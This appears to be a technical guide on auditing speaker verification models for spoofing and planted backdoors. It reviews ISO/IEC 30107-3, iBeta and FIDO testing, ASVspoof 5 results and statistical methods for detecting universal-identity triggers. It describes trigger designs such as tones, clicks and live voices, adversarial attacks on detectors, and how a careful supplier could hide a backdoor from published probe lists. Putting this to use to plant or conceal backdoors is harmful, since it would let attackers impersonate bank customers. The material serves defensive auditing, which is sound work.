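### Does the vendor know the attacks in advance?

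ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not require laboratories to keep the test attacks secret from the vendor. Its rules cover what the laboratory has to plan, do and report. When a laboratory checks a supplier's claim about one category of attack, the supplier already knows the category. The standard allows laboratories to leave sensitive details, such as how to make a species, out of reports for general circulation, which keeps those details from other attackers but not necessarily from the vendor.

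The guidance on measuring error rates under Common Criteria comes closest to a secrecy rule, recommending that the evaluator use a test crew the developer did not know beforehand. The developer then cannot tune the system to those people, but may still know which attacks to expect. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the vendor sees the attack species before a test, since this depends on the laboratory or the certification scheme.

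### Certification and laboratory schemes

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, but others have added their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies products after tests at accredited laboratories. It uses the IAPAR and rates each species separately. It has had test species for voice since December 2017. In January 2018 its draft required an IAPAR below 50% for every species and below 20% for most. In 2021 FIDO introduced two levels with limits of 15% and 7%, and in 2022 it began to replace them with a new set of levels.

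The American laboratory iBeta has its own three test levels. Buyers often see them in marketing as "ISO 30107-3 Level 1" or "Level 2", but ISO did not define them. The table gives the conditions in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

| iBeta level | Time | Tester's experience | Cost limit per instrument | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours per species or subject | None | $30 | 0% |
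| 2 | 2–4 days per species or subject | At least one earlier test of this kind | $300 | 1% |
| 3 | 7 days per species, 4 days per subject | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research | None stated | 5% |

iBeta uses six species and keeps them as uniform as possible across products, which makes results easier to compare but also makes the attacks easier to predict. Volunteers supply the photos, recordings or fingerprints, because willing subjects yield better copies than an attacker would usually obtain. The product must also work for genuine users. It may wrongly reject no more than 15% of their presentations at the first two levels and 10% at Level 3.

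In a Level 1 test of a detector, iBeta aims to make 150 attacks per species, and the detector passes only if all of them fail. Passing does not rule out successful attacks, even with the species tested. If a species had a true success rate of 2% and the attempts were independent, all 150 would fail about one time in 20.

iBeta calls the outcome conformance with the standard's testing and reporting rules, not certification of the product. It stopped using the word "certification" after an audit in March 2019. Each letter names the product version and the type of test, so a buyer can check whether the laboratory tested the whole system or only its detector. A later version of the product, perhaps with a new speaker model, would not have the same evidence behind it.

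Voice products are rare in this market. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* lists voice among the five characteristics it can test, along with face, fingerprint, iris and palm. But Veridas' Voice Shield, which passed Level 1 in December 2024, is the only product with "voice" in its name among iBeta's published letters from late 2021 to July 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that Level 3 began with face products only. A buyer of a speaker model will probably have to commission a test because there is unlikely to be an existing result.

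### How ASVspoof keeps attacks back

Before ASVspoof, researchers usually designed attacks with full knowledge of the system they were attacking, and detectors with full knowledge of the attacks. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014) argued in *ASVspoof 2015* that this had probably exaggerated both the threat and the quality of the defences. So for the first challenge, they gave teams examples of five attack algorithms, then tested the detectors on those five and on others the teams had not seen.

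In the fifth edition of ASVspoof, which ran in 2024, teams trained their systems on eight attacks and checked their progress on another eight, and the organisers ranked them on 16 more. The speakers also differed between stages, with 400 for training, 785 for development and 737 for evaluation. The recordings came from volunteers reading audiobooks at home, whereas most earlier editions used about 100 people in a studio.

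The 16 evaluation attacks are new, but *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers' first summary, shows that seven of them are modified versions of development attacks, either directly or through another evaluation attack. One, for instance, combines a synthesiser from the development set with a new final stage for producing the sound. The test therefore measures performance on both unfamiliar attacks and variations on familiar ones.

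Specialists in speech synthesis built the attacks and could tune many of them against stand-in detectors and speaker models. In *ASVspoof 5*, the paper on the database, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) divided the speakers into seven groups to keep these steps separate. They used two groups to train the attacks, two to build and test the stand-in systems, and three for the competition's own data. The organisers also evened out differences in loudness, silence and length between genuine and fake recordings. In earlier editions, a detector could exploit such accidental differences without recognising synthetic speech. An auditor's test recordings could mislead in the same way if, for example, every candidate trigger were louder than the ordinary speech.

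During the competition, teams ran their own systems on the evaluation recordings and submitted the scores, while the organisers kept the correct labels secret. In the first phase, though, teams could submit up to four sets of scores a day and see results on part of the evaluation data. In the final phase, they could submit only once. The recordings and labels are now public, so a supplier can train on them, and a good score today is weaker evidence than one from 2024. The organisers still restrict access to the protocols for generating the attacks, for ethical reasons.

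In ASVspoof, the organisers know the details of the secret attacks, but with a backdoored model the developer does. Organisers could still use the same test design to evaluate backdoor detectors.

### Closed and open conditions

ASVspoof 5 had two tracks. Track 1 tested only whether a system could tell genuine recordings from fake ones. Track 2 tested complete verification systems, which had to accept genuine speech from the right person and reject both other people and fakes, so it is the closer match to a full-system evaluation. In Track 2's scenario, the attacker sends fake speech directly into a phone line. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, that would be an injection attack and out of scope.

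Each track had a closed and an open condition. In the closed condition, all teams trained on the same data, so differences in their results reflected their methods. Track 2 teams could also use VoxCeleb2, a large collection of ordinary speech, to train the speaker model. In the open condition, teams could use outside data and large pre-trained speech models, as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation data. The open condition is closer to practice, but it is harder to know what data a pre-trained model was trained on.

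### The cost function for verification

The main measure for Track 2 was the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF. It combines three error rates at a threshold *t*:

$$\text{a-DCF}(t)=\alpha P_{\text{miss}}(t)+(1-\gamma)P_{\text{fa,non}}(t)+\gamma P_{\text{fa,spf}}(t)$$

*P*<sub>miss</sub> is the false reject rate, *P*<sub>fa,non</sub> is the false accept rate for ordinary impostors, and *P*<sub>fa,spf</sub> is the false accept rate for fakes. To set the weights, the organisers assumed that 94.05% of attempts are genuine, 0.95% come from ordinary impostors and 5% are fakes. They made wrongly accepting someone ten times as costly as wrongly rejecting someone. This gives:

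$$\alpha=\frac{1\times0.9405}{10\times0.0095+10\times0.05}\approx1.58$$

$$\gamma=\frac{10\times0.05}{10\times0.0095+10\times0.05}\approx0.84$$

The a-DCF is therefore 1.58 times the false reject rate, plus 0.16 times the false accept rate for ordinary impostors, plus 0.84 times the false accept rate for fakes. A perfect system scores 0, one that accepts everybody scores 1, and one that rejects everybody scores 1.58. A system that wrongly rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 10% of fakes scores about 0.12, mostly because of the fakes.

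Unlike RIAPAR, the a-DCF lets testers state how much worse one error is than another. A bank that expected fewer attacks or larger losses could calculate its own weights. However, the measure pools all fakes, which ISO warns against in its example of the two systems. Suppose each of the 16 attacks supplied the same number of recordings, and a system accepted every recording from one attack but made no other errors. It would accept one fake in 16 and score about 0.05, better than any system in the competition. The organisers also publish results for each attack, and an auditor should look at those first.

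The ranking also used the minimum a-DCF, which is calculated at the threshold that works best once the answers are known. A bank has to set its threshold beforehand. In Track 1, for example, the winner of the open condition separated genuine and fake speech better than any other entry, but a buyer using it at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance would have accepted every recording, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold assumed a different scale. A simple conversion largely fixed the problem.

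### What the 2024 competition found

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report results from 53 teams. The best minimum a-DCF in Track 2 was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one. If all three error rates were equal, these scores would correspond to rates of about 11% and 3%. The organisers' ECAPA-TDNN speaker model, without a detector for fakes, scored 0.69. Its equal error rate on ordinary impostors was about 5%, so most of that score came from accepting fakes.

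The team that won both conditions combined 12 detectors with a single speaker model, and other leading teams also used more detectors than speaker models. Wang and colleagues conclude that there was more to gain from improving the detectors. An auditor may therefore learn little about the speaker model from a high Track 2 score, because a strong detector can reject a sound that the speaker model would have accepted.

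The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was MaryTTS, one of the oldest designs. It joins short pieces of recorded speech, a technique that predates neural speech synthesis. Two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample were the easiest to detect in Track 1, probably because all eight training attacks used neural synthesis and the detectors had learned to recognize its traces. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect in Track 1, and the hardest was YourTTS, a modern voice-cloning system. The difficulty of an attack thus depended on the detector's training data as well as the attack's sophistication.

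Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks included adversarial alterations. One method, Malafide, targets detectors of fake speech, and another, Malacopula, targets the speaker model. Each did the most damage in the track that tested its target. Malacopula raised the typical a-DCF by more than 0.1 in the closed condition of Track 2, but it did less damage than Malafide in Track 1, which did not include a speaker model.

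After the competition, the organisers invited the five best teams from the open condition of Track 1 to test their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates among the four detectors.

| Recordings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
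| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians) | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Only one of the 20 error rates on other collections was below 10%. Even the attacks from 2015, which are primitive by current standards, produced more than twice as many errors as the newer ones. These detectors had already done well on attacks missing from their training data, so testing on unseen attacks was not enough to predict how they would do on other collections. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the detectors had learned features of particular datasets as well as general signs of fake speech.

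More varied training data helped only partly. When the organisers trained one detector on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested it on 14 collections, the average equal error rate ranged from 11.0% to 20.3%. ISO's warning that error rates do not transfer to new attacks also holds for speech, and the rates change enough to alter a buyer's decision.

The main practices differ in what they fix in advance, what they keep from the developer and what a buyer can read in the results:

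| Practice | Fixes | Withholds from the developer | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Definitions, error rates and contents of the report | Nothing by rule | Error rates for each species, with RIAPAR for full systems |
| Common Criteria | The attack potential the product must resist | The identity of the test crew | Pass or fail, with one repeatable attack enough to fail |
| iBeta | Number of species, time, cost and pass mark | No stated rule | The level passed, type of test and product version |
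| ASVspoof 5 | Recordings, costs and, in the closed condition, training data | Evaluation labels and attack details during the competition | Pooled costs and results for individual attacks |

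## Testing a suspect speaker model by presenting attacks

An auditor can test a suspect model much as a laboratory tests a product against spoofing, by enrolling some people, presenting a range of attacks and counting how many succeed. In a backdoor test, however, the attacks don't need to imitate anyone, because a trigger can be any sound. The auditor also has to count acceptances separately for each sound, because a universal identity may be one recording among thousands.

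### Defining the item under test

ISO/IEC 30107-3 uses the term "item under test" for the implementation that a laboratory evaluates. For a speaker model, the definition of this item should cover the weights file, how the system prepares the audio, how many recordings each user enrols, how the system combines them, and which scoring rule and threshold it applies. A checksum of the weights file ties the results to one version.

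Some systems also normalise their scores, which changes how a universal identity behaves. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) gives a common formula. The system compares both the probe and the enrolled speaker with a fixed set of other people, measures how far the score between the two exceeds each one's usual scores, and averages the two results. If a trigger scores about 0.8 against everyone, that score is normal for the trigger but very unusual for a customer, so the trigger ends up with roughly half the normalised score of a genuine user who also scored 0.8. Testing without normalisation would therefore overstate the risk to a system that uses it, but testing only with normalisation might miss the backdoor.

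If the product includes a fake-speech detector, the auditor should run the test with the detector off and again with it on. The first run shows how the speaker model itself responds, and the second shows what an attacker would face.

### The panel and the probes

The auditor next enrols a panel of people whose speech the supplier has never had. A supplier who knew the panel could train the model to reject the trigger for those people and accept it for everyone else. Popular public collections such as VoxCeleb are a poor choice because many suppliers train on them. Marras and colleagues used separate groups of people to develop and test master voices, which are recordings that each match many people. They trained the speaker models on 5,205 people, tuned the master voices on another 1,000 and measured success on a further 1,000.

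A small panel can produce false alarms. If an ordinary voice matches each person 1% of the time, about one voice in 1,000 will match at least three members of a 20-person panel by chance, an apparent acceptance rate of 15%. On a panel of 300, a 15% rate would take 45 matches, which would almost never happen by chance. The panel should also resemble the expected customers in sex, age, language and accent, because a trigger may work much better on some groups than on others.

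The sounds to present come from families, which play the part of attack species. Published attacks suggest most of them:

| Family | Reason to include it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tones | Triggers of Zhai and colleagues | Pitch, loudness, alone or under speech |
| Clicks | Triggers of Fortier and colleagues | Type of click, spacing, position in the recording |
| Noises | Easy to produce and play | Frequency range, loudness, length |
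| Prosody changes | Pitch and loudness triggers of Cai and colleagues | Speed and depth of the change |
| Converted and synthetic voices | Trigger of *MASTERKEY* | Voice, software, sentence |
| Ordinary voices | Triggers of Zhao and colleagues | Speaker, language, sentence, microphone |

Zhai and colleagues found that louder tones succeeded more often, but they chose quiet ones so that people would not notice them. An auditor has no reason to hide the tones and should test both loud and quiet ones.

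The auditor needs several recordings of each voice. ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls such a set a "series", defined as attack instruments that share a production method and a source person. A trigger might be one recording or anything a particular person says, so the results should show the acceptance rate for each recording and for each voice.

### Scoring every probe against every speaker

The auditor then compares every probe with every enrolled speaker. Speaker evaluations often save effort by testing only some of the pairs. The 1998 NIST evaluation, for example, compared each test recording with only ten enrolled speakers. To study individual speakers in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) had one system run again on all the combinations. This raised the number of impostor trials in the part of the data they analysed from 4,763 to 399,462.

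With access to the weights, comparing every probe with every speaker takes little computation. For example, 4,000 probes and 300 speakers with ten enrolment recordings each make 1.2 million pairs, but the model has to process only 7,000 recordings, and the rest is simple arithmetic on embeddings. Through a query interface, the same test could take 1.2 million separate requests, so an auditor would have to use fewer probes or negotiate with the supplier.

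The result is a grid with a row for each probe and a column for each speaker. The most important number is the share of speakers that a probe matches:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of speakers, and *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if the system accepts probe *i* as speaker *j* and 0 otherwise. The false accept rate is the share of speakers each probe is accepted as, averaged over all probes, and it can hide a backdoor almost completely.

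Suppose 999 ordinary voices each match 1% of the panel and one trigger matches 92%, the highest success rate that Zhao and colleagues reported. The overall false accept rate is:

$$\frac{999\times1\%+1\times92\%}{1000}\approx1.09\%$$

The trigger has raised the error rate on ordinary impostors by about 0.09 percentage points. ASVspoof's combined metric, the a-DCF, gives these errors a weight of 0.16, so it rises by about 0.00014. The best system in the 2024 competition scored 0.07, about 500 times that increase.

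Ordinary variation between groups of people would hide such a change. Doddington and colleagues cite an analysis of the previous year's evaluation in which different random selections of speakers changed the false accept rate by a factor of nine at the same false reject rate.

Reporting by species, as ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires, is also too coarse. If the 1,000 voices counted as one species, its IAPAR would still be 1.09%. The standard separates species because an attacker will use whichever one works, and the same reasoning applies to single recordings. A report that treats each probe as its own species would show one rate of 92% and 999 rates near 1%.

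The columns of the grid can also help identify faulty enrolment recordings. A speaker who matches an unusual number of probes may have a faulty recording, such as one that is mostly silence, which would inflate the rates of many probes at once.

The auditor should also check how many speakers several probes match in total, because some attackers use more than one trigger. Zhai and colleagues' 20 tones together succeeded against 63.5% of enrolments in one model, but a single tone might have matched only a few percent. If *k* probes together cover a share *c* of the speakers, the best of them must cover at least *c*/*k*, which is 3.2% here. That rate would be unremarkable for a voice but can be suspicious for a tone, because in a clean x-vector model all 20 tones together succeeded against 0.0% of enrolments on TIMIT and 0.8% on VoxCeleb. Each family of probes therefore needs its own alarm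 level. If the real system allows *n* attempts, the report should give the combined coverage of *n* probes.

### Wolves and wolf attack probability

Biometric testers have studied unusually successful impostors for decades. Doddington and colleagues called them wolves, and called speakers who are easy to imitate lambs. Most speakers are sheep, whom systems handle well, while goats are hard to recognise and account for many false rejections. A universal identity is an extreme case of a wolf, created artificially.

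Doddington and colleagues looked for these types among female speakers recorded over the telephone. To find wolves, they compared the highest scores each speaker reached against anyone else's enrolment. If all speakers were alike, differences as large as those they found would have less than a 1% probability of arising. However, they doubted that wolves were a separate class and thought it more likely that people differ by degrees. Some of the differences might also have come from the speakers' telephones. An auditor should therefore expect a clean model to show a range of acceptance rates, with some voices well above average.

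Doddington's wolves are people, but an attacker can use any sound. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, extended the idea to every possible input, including artificial ones. Their measure is the success rate of the best single input:

$$\mathrm{WAP}=\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Pr[\text{the system accepts }x\text{ as speaker }j]$$

The wolf attack probability is defined for an attacker who knows the matching algorithm but has no sample of the victim, which also describes someone with a universal identity. A "universal wolf" is an input that matches every enrolled person. The false accept rate cannot exceed the wolf attack probability but can be far lower, so a low false accept rate doesn't rule out a universal wolf.

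In the auditor's grid, the false accept rate is the average of the rows' rates, and the estimated wolf attack probability is the highest. The estimate is a lower bound, since the true maximum also covers sounds the auditor never tried.

Une and colleagues found strong wolves in two systems that nobody had tampered with. One was a fingerprint algorithm that counts matching minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. At a strict setting, a random print with 40 minutiae had a chance of about 1 in 2<sup>111</sup> of matching a given person. An impossible print with minutiae in all 400 available positions had a chance of about 1 in 2<sup>21</sup> at the same setting and about 57% at the loosest setting.

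The other was a finger-vein algorithm that labelled each point of an image as vein, background or ambiguous. It counted a mismatch only where one image had vein and the other had background. An image with every point labelled ambiguous therefore had no mismatches with anyone and matched every user at any threshold. Une and colleagues found this by studying the matching rule, and had not found a real image that would produce those labels in the complete system. Still, a tester who used only realistic fingers would never try either wolf, which is a good reason to include sounds that no customer would make when testing a speaker model.

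Speaker verification has had similar weaknesses. In *Theoretical Vulnerabilities in MAP Speaker Adaptation*, Ohki and Otsuka (2017) studied an older design without neural embeddings. Its equal error rate was between 0.8% and 1.4%, about as good as a current model's, but they found inputs that matched about half the enrolled speakers on the first attempt and pairs of inputs that matched 98% to 99% of them within two attempts. They assumed that an attacker could feed data directly into the matching algorithm, so the result may not apply to attacks made through a microphone.

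The wolf attack probability can also serve as a pass mark. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) calls a system δ-secure if no input matches a fraction δ or more of its users. A buyer might require, for example, that no tested sound match 10% or more of the panel. An auditor can prove that a model fails this requirement by finding one such sound, but testing cannot rule out an untested sound that matches as many speakers.

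### How many people a clean model confuses

The auditor needs to know what acceptance rates a clean model produces, because a high rate alone is not enough to establish tampering. Master voices give an idea of the worst case for a clean model. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) describes master faces, the equivalent for face recognition, as synthetic wolves.

The table shows the average share of people that Marras and colleagues matched in VGGVox, a clean speaker model. They attacked women with female voices and men with male voices. They used each ordinary voice as the starting point for a master voice and averaged ten recordings for each enrolment.

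| Threshold | Ordinary voices, women | Master voices, women | Ordinary voices, men | Master voices, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false accept rate | 2.4% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 38.0% |
| Equal error rate | 32.3% | 96.7% | 13.0% | 97.1% |

At the looser threshold, a clean model behaves almost as if it had a universal identity, partly because VGGVox is weak by current standards, with an equal error rate of 11.3% in this set-up. An auditor who tested at the equal error rate would still find it hard to tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness.

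At the strict threshold, ordinary and master voices are much further apart. The master voices needed many rounds of adjustment against the model. An auditor's probes come from a list that nobody has tuned to the model, so a probe that matches 70% of the panel needs an explanation.

The auditor can compare the suspect model with several reference models from other sources, presenting the same probes to the same panel on each and setting every threshold to give the same false accept rate. The number of probes must match because the highest false accept rate among 10,000 voices will usually exceed the highest among 100, even in a clean model. Settings also affect which individuals stand out. In 12 tests on one collection of iris images, *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that who counted as a wolf depended on how the system was calibrated as well as on the person.

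Results with master voices may also help interpret a difference between models. Marras and colleagues tuned recordings to one of four models and tried them on the other three. The recordings matched 36% to 90% of women in the model they were tuned to, but only 3% to 9% in the others, not much more than ordinary voices did. Master voices made with voice-cloning software transferred better. In one experiment, they matched 38.5% of women in the model they were tuned to and 12.9% to 29.9% in the other three.

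A voice that matches many people in every model is probably a natural wolf. An untuned voice that matches many people only in the suspect model is a stronger sign of a backdoor. It isn't proof, because a clean model can have an accidental weakness of its own, as the ECAPA-TDNN model in *MASTERKEY* did. The comparison would also mislead if the reference models were trained on the same poisoned recordings.

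Before reporting a suspected backdoor, the auditor should retest the suspicious probe on a new panel, because the highest of several thousand rates is probably partly due to chance. Varying the probe helps show what the model is responding to. For a suspicious voice, for example, the auditor could try other sentences by the same person, the same sentence by other people, and the original recording at a different volume.

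### How many trials are enough

If a probe matches nobody, the auditor still has to work out how often it might match people outside the panel. Suppose its true acceptance rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no acceptances in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

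Under the "rule of 3", an auditor who sees no acceptances among 300 people can be 95% confident that the probe matches less than 1% of similar people. The rule is common in medicine as well as biometrics. Slides from NIST (2015) list a 1983 medical article on it, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?*, alongside *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002).

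The 95% confidence level applies to one probe at a time. An auditor who wants the same confidence about 4,000 probes at once has to divide the 5% allowed error by 4,000, which raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 11.3/*n*. For a panel of 300, the bound is then 3.8%, still low enough to rule out a universal identity among the sounds tested.

The rule fails if the auditor counts every pair as an independent trial. Each randomly chosen speaker gives new information about how widely a fixed probe matches, but testing 300 voices against 1,000 speakers does not give 300,000 independent trials. A wolf among the voices will probably match hundreds of speakers, but if there is no wolf among them, testing against another thousand speakers won't find one. Similarly, one lamb on the panel can add acceptances to the results for many voices. Several recordings of one voice are not independent either.

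Suppose an auditor gets no acceptances in those 300,000 pairs and applies the rule of 3 to all of them, which gives a false accept rate below 0.001%. If one voice in 1,000 were a trigger that matched 92% of people, the true rate would be at least 0.092%, but a random sample of 300 voices would miss every such trigger about 74% of the time.

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general standard for biometric tests, recognises this limitation by placing the rule under a heading that assumes "independent identically distributed comparisons" (Standards Australia edition, 2022). The FIDO Alliance's requirements cover both the rule and bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data. For this grid, the auditor should draw whole voices and whole speakers, because drawing individual pairs would again treat the comparisons as independent.

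Khazem measured how much it matters when a test wrongly treats pairs that share identities as independent. He used image collections, such as birds, cars and landmarks, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same thing. A standard calculation that assumed independence was supposed to keep the false accept rate below a target 95% of the time, but in the worst case it failed in 55% of the samples. He did not test speech, but speaker embeddings have the same structure of shared identities.

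A group of 1,000 people forms 499,500 pairs. If the overall false accept rate is 1% and the standard deviation of people's individual rates is also 1%, his formula shows that these pairs provide only about as much information as 24,000 independent trials. An auditor learns more from adding new voices and speakers than from recording the same ones again.

### What a list of candidate triggers can find

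Searching a list of plausible triggers can work, at least in favourable conditions. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) planted backdoors in 50 face recognition networks. Each network had a different accessory as its trigger, such as a hat, a mask or sunglasses, and identified anyone wearing it as a chosen person. They then searched a list of 50 similar accessories. If a network's trigger was a pair of red sunglasses, for example, the list contained a different model of red sunglasses.

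A brute-force search pasted each accessory onto test photos in many positions and sizes and recorded how often the network gave the attacker's answer. A guided search used the network's internals to reconstruct a rough image of the trigger, then looked for accessories that resembled it. The table shows how often each search ranked an object of the right type and colour among its five best candidates, and how often its top candidate worked on more than 80% of photos.

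| Test | Right object in top five: brute force | Right object in top five: guided | Working trigger: brute force | Working trigger: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 accessories | 56% | 74% | 82% | 92% |
| The same list plus 101 other objects | 38% | 68% | 84% | 96% |
| Triggers that combine two accessories | 0% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The comparison of 74% with 56% is the study's main result, but an auditor may care more about the last two columns. An auditor can reject a model after finding any sound that works, even if it isn't the one the attacker chose. By that measure, brute force succeeded in 82% of the networks, and a longer list didn't lower the success rate. It mostly failed when the trigger was a combination, such as a hat worn with a bow tie. In speech, a comparable trigger might be a certain tone played under a certain sentence, and an auditor who presents tones and sentences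 separately would miss it.

The search also raised many false alarms. In a separate test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues flagged a network if any object worked on more than 80% of photos. The guided search flagged 94% of the backdoored networks, but also half of the clean ones. The 94% is presumably an average over several runs, since one run on ten networks can only give a multiple of 10%. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to biases the networks had picked up unintentionally, much like natural wolves.

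The search had two advantages that an auditor of a speaker model lacks. The people who listed the accessories knew which kinds to include, and the networks chose from a fixed set of people, which gave the search a definite wrong answer to look for. The study does support testing by family, because a similar object often worked as well as the original.

### Common errors

Using only a ready-made collection of fake speech as probes may miss a backdoor, because the fakes imitate people, while the trigger may be a tone, a click or a real person's natural voice. The range of speakers is also limited. Track 2 of ASVspoof 5, for example, has 395,924 fake recordings for evaluation, according to Wang and colleagues, but only 367 target speakers. If the product's detector is on, it may also reject every probe as synthetic and so hide the speaker model's response.

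Another mistake is to rely on the supplier's threshold without checking it. The right threshold depends on how the system enrols people and how long the recordings are. For VGGVox, Marras and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.806 to get a false accept rate of 1% when comparing two clips of 2.58 seconds. They needed 0.834 for full-length clips, and 0.859 for short clips compared against an average of ten enrolment recordings. When they kept the lowest threshold but enrolled ten recordings, ordinary female voices matched 6.9% of women instead of 2.4%, and master voices matched 85% instead of 69%.

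The auditor should therefore measure the false accept rate on the panel and use it to set a threshold, then report results at both that threshold and the supplier's, since the buyer may use the supplier's. If the supplier's threshold is much looser than the stated error rate implies, the auditor should ask why, because a low threshold makes a universal identity easier to plant.

If customers will use the telephone, testing with clean audio can lead to both false alarms and missed attacks. False alarms can occur because some sounds that fool a model lose their effect before they reach it. In simulations of a loudspeaker, room and microphone, the share of women that master voices matched in VGGVox fell from 89.6% to 9.3%. It fell only to 39.2% when Marras and colleagues prepared the recordings for playback.

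Testing only with clean audio can also miss a backdoor. A supplier who expects a model to run in a call centre could train it on a trigger that has passed through a phone line, and the model might not respond to a clean version of it. The auditor should put both the enrolment recordings and the probes through the same processing as real calls. Wang and colleagues describe a precedent in ASVspoof 5, whose organisers passed part of the evaluation data through speech compression formats such as AMR and Speex and through a simulated call from a mobile phone.

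Clean versions are still worth testing alongside the telephone ones. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a caller could not use a trigger at 6,000 hertz against the bank. But if the model accepted that tone as a match for most of the speakers on the panel, the auditor would still have good reason to distrust the model.

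## What a clean result leaves unknown when the trigger is secret

Suppose the auditor tests several thousand sounds and none matches more than a few people on the panel. In a spoofing test, this result would give some confidence even about attacks the laboratory had not tried, but in a backdoor test it can give a lot of confidence or almost none, depending on the kind of trigger the supplier might have chosen.

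### Where the comparison with spoofing breaks down

A spoofing attack has to sound like its victim, so a new voice-cloning program is built to produce much the same sound as existing ones and probably makes some of the same mistakes. Training on known attacks gave the ASVspoof 5 detectors some ability to detect unknown ones. They made more errors on unfamiliar collections, but even their worst equal error rate, 26.6%, was well below the 50% expected from guessing.

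A trigger doesn't have to sound like any particular person. *STEP* reviews attacks that use ultrasonic signals, the acoustics of a particular room, changes in emotion and padding added to a recording, among other things. If a thousand tones fail to trigger a backdoor, the auditor still learns almost nothing about how the model responds to a room's echo, because a supplier can plant one trigger without the other.

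Spoofing tests also look for accidental weaknesses. If a detector misses replays from certain loudspeakers, the cause is usually a gap in its training data, and a tester who tries many loudspeakers has a fair chance of finding it. A malicious supplier can choose the weakness after reading the test. The families of sounds in the previous section come from published papers, which the supplier can read too. A clean result on them is therefore good evidence that the model has no backdoor from a careless supplier, or from an honest one who trained on recordings that somebody else had poisoned by a published method, but weak evidence that a careful supplier has not planted one. Keeping the list of probes secret, as ASVspoof's organisers do with their attacks, prevents the supplier from training the model to ignore those particular sounds, but does not make the list any more likely to include the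 trigger.

The comparison fails most completely when the trigger is the attacker's own live voice, as in the any-utterance version of Zhao and colleagues' attack. The attacker calls the bank, gives a customer's name and speaks normally. A fake-speech detector checks whether speech is live and human, and this speech is both, so even a perfect detector would let every such call through. The call might formally count as a presentation attack, since ISO/IEC's definition includes human characteristics as well as artefacts, but there is no artefact to detect. A good detector could still stop a synthetic trigger like the one in *MASTERKEY*.

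### How many sounds a search needs

If a share *q* of all voices would open the model, the chance that *n* randomly chosen voices include at least one of them is:

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

If one voice in a million activates the trigger, a test with 10,000 voices has about a 1% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about three million voices for a 95% chance. This is the rule of 3 again, with *n* now counting probes instead of people on the panel. By the same rule, a clean result from 10,000 voices rules out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that more than about one voice in 3,300 would activate.

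The auditor would need three million voices, more than 1,500 times the 1,922 speakers across ASVspoof 5's three stages. Synthetic voices could supply some of them, but only the kinds of voice that the software produces.

| What opens the model | Share of probes that work | Chance that 10,000 probes find it | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common kind of voice | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
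| A rare kind of voice | 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |
| The rare voice saying one of 1,000 possible phrases | 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

If the trigger is a single secret recording, the chance of finding it by trial is effectively nil. Three seconds of telephone-quality sound contain 24,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible recordings has almost 58,000 digits. Most of these recordings are noise, but there are still far too many that sound like speech to try them all.

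An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has the best chance of finding the backdoor if it responds to more than the supplier intended. In *MASTERKEY*, a model poisoned with one sentence also accepted other sentences in the same voice. *You Are the Trigger* measured a similar effect in speech recognition by testing backdoored models on the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to the target's. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of the other speakers' recordings set off the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and ten of the 16 speakers set it off at least once, but almost none did when the target was Michael Sheen. Voice similarity did not fully explain which speakers set off a backdoor, so an auditor cannot easily predict how many other voices will trigger one built for a secret voice.

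Tones are much easier to search. Guo and colleagues reproduced the tone attack with 40 tones between 0 and 20,000 hertz, about one every 500 hertz. An auditor could test the same range every 50 hertz with 400 tones, which would take 40 minutes at six seconds each. The time needed makes such an attack impractical over the phone but hardly matters in a laboratory. However, the sweep covers only single tones, and those 400 tones make 79,800 pairs and 64 million sequences of three.

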